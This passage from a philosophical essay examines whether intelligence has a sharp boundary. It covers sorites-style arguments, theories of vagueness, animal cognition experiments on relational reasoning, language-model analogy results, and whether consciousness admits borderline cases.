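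Supervaluationists think that the meaning of "intelligent" allows us to draw the line in several places, and that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable line. If any line from 40 to 60 is acceptable, "the crow is intelligent" is true on some lines and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "The crow is either intelligent or not" is true on every line. So is "there is a score at which intelligence begins", which makes premise 2 false, even though no statement naming a particular score is true on every line. Critics find this odd because we normally expect a true "there is" statement to have a true example.

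Another approach is to let truth come in degrees. Suppose that "a being with this score is intelligent" is completely false at 40, completely true at 60, and 0.05 truer with each point in between. It is then 0.5 true of the crow. In a common version of this theory, an "if" statement whose second part is less true than its first loses the difference:

truth of "if A, then B" = 1 − (truth of A − truth of B)

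When "a score of 51 is intelligent" is 0.55 true and "a score of 50 is intelligent" is 0.50 true, "if a score of 51 is intelligent, then so is a score of 50" is 1 − (0.55 − 0.50), or 0.95 true. Each step seems acceptable because it is nearly true, but twenty such steps take us from complete truth to complete falsehood. It is hard to explain, though, why the crow should get 0.5 and not 0.48. The usual rules also make "the crow is intelligent and it is not intelligent" 0.5 true, although it looks like a plain contradiction.

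Contextualists think the boundary moves with the conversation. When we compare two neighbouring scores, we treat them alike, so the line is never between the two we are looking at. Diana Raffman and two psychologists found a related effect with colours, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. People went along a series of shades from blue to green, and once they had switched to saying "green", they kept saying it on the way back, even for shades they had just called blue. Delia Graff Fara thought the line depends on the speaker's interests. On her view, a researcher choosing birds for a puzzle experiment might correctly call the crow intelligent, while an engineer looking for something to run a power station might correctly deny it.

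The same answers apply to an AI system in the doubtful range. An epistemicist will say that it either is or isn't intelligent, though nobody can know which, while a contextualist will say that the answer depends on who is asking and why. All of these theories face a further problem, because the doubtful range has no clear edges either. We can't say exactly when twilight begins, and the limits of 40 and 60 were exact only to keep the example simple.

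Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but we can reject the original argument without choosing one. Under each theory, clear cases remain clear, and the crow is not equal to a bacterium just because it is a borderline case.

### Four claims about the boundary

People who say that there is "no clear line" between intelligent and unintelligent beings may mean any of four things.

| Claim | A similar case | What would support it |
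|---|---|---|
| The boundary is vague | Day and night | People who know all the facts still hesitate over some cases |
| The boundary is sharp but unknown | The freezing point of a liquid nobody has tested | Many properties change together at one point |
| There are several boundaries | Growing up, since people reach full height and support themselves at different ages | Some beings are clearly above the line for one ability and clearly below it for another |
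| There is no boundary | Phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released | Nothing fits the word, or everything does |

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to a category, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and later asked them again. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their minds on 22 percent of the intermediate cases but on fewer than 3 percent of the clear ones, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the changes. "Fruit" has clear cases as well as doubtful ones, and people can be unsure about olives and still be sure about apples.

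Missing evidence can look like vagueness. Researchers disagree about whether ravens plan or just pick what they have learned to value, but better experiments could settle that. If researchers knew exactly how ravens choose a tool and still couldn't agree on whether to call it planning, the word would be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a snake to illustrate the risk of giving up too early. An anatomist can find where the snake's tail begins by following the ribs, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

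The evidence on animals and machines best fits the view that intelligence has several vague boundaries. Scrub jays have good memories but fail the mirror test, and GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but could not store new memories. Sharpening a single boundary would not help us classify either of them.

### Vagueness from having several abilities

"Tall" is vague because nobody can say how many centimetres are enough, but "taller" is precise. "Intelligent" and "more intelligent" are both vague. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions "intelligent" as a word that leaves open which qualities count, how to weigh them and how much of them is enough. In 1964, William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree from vagueness about which combination of features a word requires.

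The two invented systems from the discussion of averages show the difference. System A scores 90 on memory and tool use and 30 on planning and self-knowledge, while system B scores 60 on everything. Suppose we settle the question of degree by requiring an average of at least 55, and that memory and tool use together can reasonably get anything from 30 to 70 percent of the total weight.

| Combined weight of memory and tool use | System A | System B |
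|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48 | 60 |
| 40% | 54 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 66 | 60 |
| 70% | 72 | 60 |

System B passes whichever weights we choose, but system A passes only with some, so A is a borderline case even though the cut-off is exact. The same range of weights leaves it unclear which system is more intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons using words of this kind are often vague, because there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, and we may be unable to say which is redder.

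The original sorites argument needs a series in which each member has slightly less of some quality than the one before. With several abilities there are many such series, and a being can be near the end of one and the start of another. A nutcracker would be in a very different place if we lined up animals by how long they remember hidden food than if we lined them up by how they respond to a mirror.

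Machines raise a further difficulty, because we may not know what kind of thing "intelligent" refers to. Schwitzgebel discusses the philosopher David Papineau's example of an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Whether the word applied to it depended on whether the word meant a substance from whales or anything with that look and use, which nobody had needed to decide before. "Intelligent" may be similar. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only results, while Chollet's also counts what it took to reach them, so people could agree on every test score of a language model and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

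### What clear cases leave open

A person is clearly intelligent and a stone is not. This refutes the claim that there is no difference at all, but it doesn't tell us much about where the difference lies. A person and a stone differ in memory, planning, tool use and self-awareness, so comparing them can't show whether there is one boundary or many.

Clear cases also don't show that the boundary falls between humans and everything else. Someone could accept the reply about day and night and still put the line below crows, below bees or between adults and infants. Defending a line around humans requires evidence that something changes there.

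Humans look very different from chimpanzees partly because all the species in between are extinct. If some of them had survived, we might find it much harder to say where human intelligence begins, even though humans and chimpanzees would be the same as they are now. A gap between living species makes it easier to draw a line, but it doesn't show that the two sides differ in kind.

### Degree and kind

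In 2008, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* that there is such a change. Darwin had called the difference between human and animal minds one of degree, not kind. Penn and colleagues accept that humans evolved from other animals by small steps, but think the result is a deep discontinuity in how minds work. In their view, many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but only humans can reason about relations between relations when the things involved look nothing alike. A child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though a nest doesn't look like a doghouse.

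Much of the evidence comes from a test called relational matching. An animal sees a pair of identical items, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets. Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass without reasoning about sameness, by choosing the set that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

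An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports this explanation. They taught two baboons and two people to match sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the icons were alike, but fell to chance when they differed. Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this pattern. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, while two have only 1, which is much harder to tell from 0. Someone who understood "same" and "different" as opposites would not find two icons harder.

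The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy came from a chimpanzee named Sarah. In 1981 Douglas Gillan and colleagues reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and a can opener. No one has replicated this result. Later tests with geometric shapes suggested that she was counting changes. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because both involved two changes.

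Chimpanzees have also used a scale model to find a hidden drink. Six of seven succeeded when the miniature hiding places looked like the real ones. Two of the seven succeeded when all the hiding places looked the same and only position could guide them. Even those two might have learned to match each place in the model to a real one, since the four positions never changed.

One of several good replies to Penn and colleagues is that some people also respond to the amount of variety in a display. Penn and colleagues report that most people, but not all, treat "same" and "different" as strictly separate. If some humans respond more as pigeons do, this test does not cleanly separate humans from pigeons.

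Another reply is that symbols and teaching could explain much of the difference. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie have argued that words for relations help both children and apes notice them. In one experiment that Penn and colleagues cite, chimpanzees that had used plastic tokens as symbols passed a relational matching test that used pairs. In 2014 Christie and Gentner found that hearing a word for the relation helped young children pass too. Penn and colleagues insist that the difference goes deeper than language or culture, but the results of training with symbols make it hard to know how much deeper.

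Newer experiments have also weakened some of the evidence used by Penn and colleagues. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could match pairs of items by the relation within each pair, after training only on matching items alike in colour, shape or number. The crows had not practised the relational task, so extended training on it can't explain their success. But they could still have compared how varied the pairs looked, so the experiment doesn't refute the explanation Penn and colleagues prefer.

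The evidence therefore supports a large gap between humans and other living animals in one important ability, but it is weaker evidence that other animals lack the ability entirely. Most experiments involved very few animals, and showing that an animal could have used a simpler method doesn't prove that it did.

Machines make it even harder to use relational reasoning to set humans apart. In 2023 Holyoak, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, reported with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu that the language model GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of a set of analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later found that GPT models did much worse when the problems used an unfamiliar alphabet. Those models are now old, and the best current ones prove new theorems, which takes a great deal of reasoning about abstract relations. A threshold based on this ability would group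 such models with humans and exclude chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees, unlike the models, keep learning from experience.

Part of the dispute is about what "continuity" means. Penn and colleagues describe a discontinuity in the *degree* to which humans and other animals can reason in this way, so they don't deny that degrees are involved. *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate* offers a formal definition of continuity and concludes that Penn and colleagues are right, but people who prefer another definition need not agree.

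Whether two things differ in degree or in kind is also a separate question from whether the boundary between them is vague. A caterpillar and a butterfly seem to differ in kind even though no exact moment divides them, while the law draws an exact line between minors and adults who may differ in age by only a day. Showing that human intelligence arose gradually would therefore not prove Darwin's claim that it differs from animal intelligence only in degree, and showing that it differs in kind would not establish a sharp boundary. De Waal's gradual levels of self-awareness, for example, allow for large differences between the highest and lowest levels.

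### A cluster of abilities that support each other

Some philosophers of science think that a category can be real without a sharp boundary or a feature that every member shares. One such category is a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers share many features because they share ancestors and breed with each other, but a tiger without stripes is still a tiger, and hybrids are borderline cases. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies this view of categories to intelligence.

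On this view, intelligence consists of abilities such as memory and reasoning, along with whatever makes them support each other. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress may rely more on what they already know. No single ability is essential, so a being with most of these abilities is clearly intelligent, and one with half may be a borderline case. Reynolds would therefore test whether abilities last. If a system scores 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems tomorrow, the first score is poor evidence of how stable the ability is.

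This is a reasonable middle position because it explains how intelligence could be more than a list of abilities without requiring a threshold. Whether it is true depends on whether the abilities support each other. Correlations between individuals can't show this, as Thomson's model of overlapping components demonstrated, and among animals the correlations are weak. A better test is to see what happens to the other abilities when one is damaged. Clive Wearing's brain damage took away his memory for events and his ability to imagine the future, but not his musical skill. So even in humans, some abilities depend on each other much more than others do.

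Applying the idea to machines is harder. Reynolds argues that long-term memory matters more than its equal share, 10 percent, of the score used by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system that can't store anything can't build on experience. But Reynolds's example weights, based mainly on human test scores, give memory storage only 7 percent. With those weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64, although it still stores nothing. Reynolds presents the weights only as a starting point, but they show how hard it is to find out which abilities hold the cluster together in a machine. Human correlations are a poor guide because nearly every healthy person can store new memories.

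### Intelligence as a label

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam think that even calling intelligence a cluster of traits claims too much. They call it a label humans have attached to a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real but appears only to someone standing in the right place with the right kind of eyes.

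They think people call something intelligent when it solves a problem in an unexpected way. Californian ground squirrels chew old rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which hides their scent, and people find this clever. When one of these squirrels freezes in front of a car, nobody calls it intelligent. Yet freezing also protects squirrels from their natural predators, which notice movement. Once we learn that an animal follows a fixed routine, we are less surprised and often stop calling it intelligent.

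There is good evidence that resemblance to humans influences what gets called intelligent. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* points out that intelligence tests still favour vision over hearing, touch and smell, and that the animals people consider most intelligent tend to look and act like us. The mirror test is an obvious example.

Desmond and Haslam also warn, convincingly, against inferring one ability from another. If a sea otter uses tools, it is not safe to assume that it can also plan or recognise itself. The same assumption is safe about a human stranger, because these abilities develop together in children.

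But their view goes too far if it means that nothing is there apart from our expectations. Whether a crow picks the tool that fits the apparatus does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. The traits also have a small positive correlation on average in animals, so they are not completely independent. We do, however, choose to group these particular abilities under one word. The label view and the cluster view can agree about humans, in whom the traits occur together, but they disagree about whether "intelligence" refers to anything unified in an octopus or a language model.

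### Lines that people draw for a purpose

We sometimes need an exact line even when the facts don't supply one. In most countries, people legally become adults at 18. Nobody thinks they mature overnight, but a polling station can't assess every voter's maturity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "child" doesn't ordinarily mean "anyone under eighteen". Someone who uses the word that way is changing its meaning for a special purpose, and others can accept the change without believing that childhood really ends at 18.

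We can show that a particular line drawn through a vague boundary is a bad one, even if we can't show that it is false. A good line is simple to apply, classifies clear cases correctly, and serves its purpose. A voting age of 40 would be exact but would exclude people who are clearly adults. Different purposes need different lines, which is why many countries set one age for driving and another for buying alcohol.

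Companies have drawn similar lines for AI. In 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. This is a poor test of intelligence, since a narrow system could earn a fortune, though it may be a sensible way to divide money between business partners. In October 2025 the two companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that how the panel would decide is a difficult question. The experts would have to set a standard themselves before checking whether a system met it, because studying the system more closely wouldn't reveal one.

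A hospital choosing a system to monitor patients could set minimum scores for the abilities the job requires and ignore the rest. A law to prevent suffering would need a different boundary, because an animal may be able to suffer without being good at puzzles.

An exact line separates nearly identical cases and encourages people to aim for the line. A developer might improve a system by one point on the easiest test just to pass. A vague standard makes this harder but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it, and two judges may treat the same borderline case differently. Which problem is worse depends on the purpose, so choosing an exact or a vague standard doesn't tell us whether intelligence itself has a boundary.

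### Borderline intelligence and borderline consciousness

Some philosophers accept that intelligence has borderline cases but deny that consciousness does. They use "consciousness" to mean having any experience at all. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares it to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light. Likewise, a creature whose experience is faint or confused is still conscious.

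Michael Antony gives a more detailed argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). To understand a borderline case of baldness, we imagine a row of people with less and less hair. Antony thinks we can't imagine a similar row for consciousness, because nothing plays the part of the hair. Any stage we imagine from the inside either includes some experience or has none. We can easily imagine such a row for intelligence, with animals that remember less and less or solve fewer and fewer problems. The philosopher Luke Roelofs rejects borderline consciousness but accepts that "intelligent subject" is a vague term.

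Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness has borderline cases too. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line. Most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information, so a sharp line would be surprising if they are right. Schwitzgebel replies to Antony and Simon that we can't imagine a borderline experience because there is nothing definite that it is like. Demanding to imagine one is like demanding that a shade between blue and green match a sample of pure green.

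This reply shows that our failure to imagine a borderline case is weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't show that such cases do exist. Schwitzgebel's argument that they do depends on accepting that consciousness arises from gradual physical processes. A borderline case of intelligence also need not be a borderline case of consciousness. A crow could be clearly conscious even if it's unclear whether it is intelligent, and a machine could clearly meet many definitions of intelligence without having any experiences.
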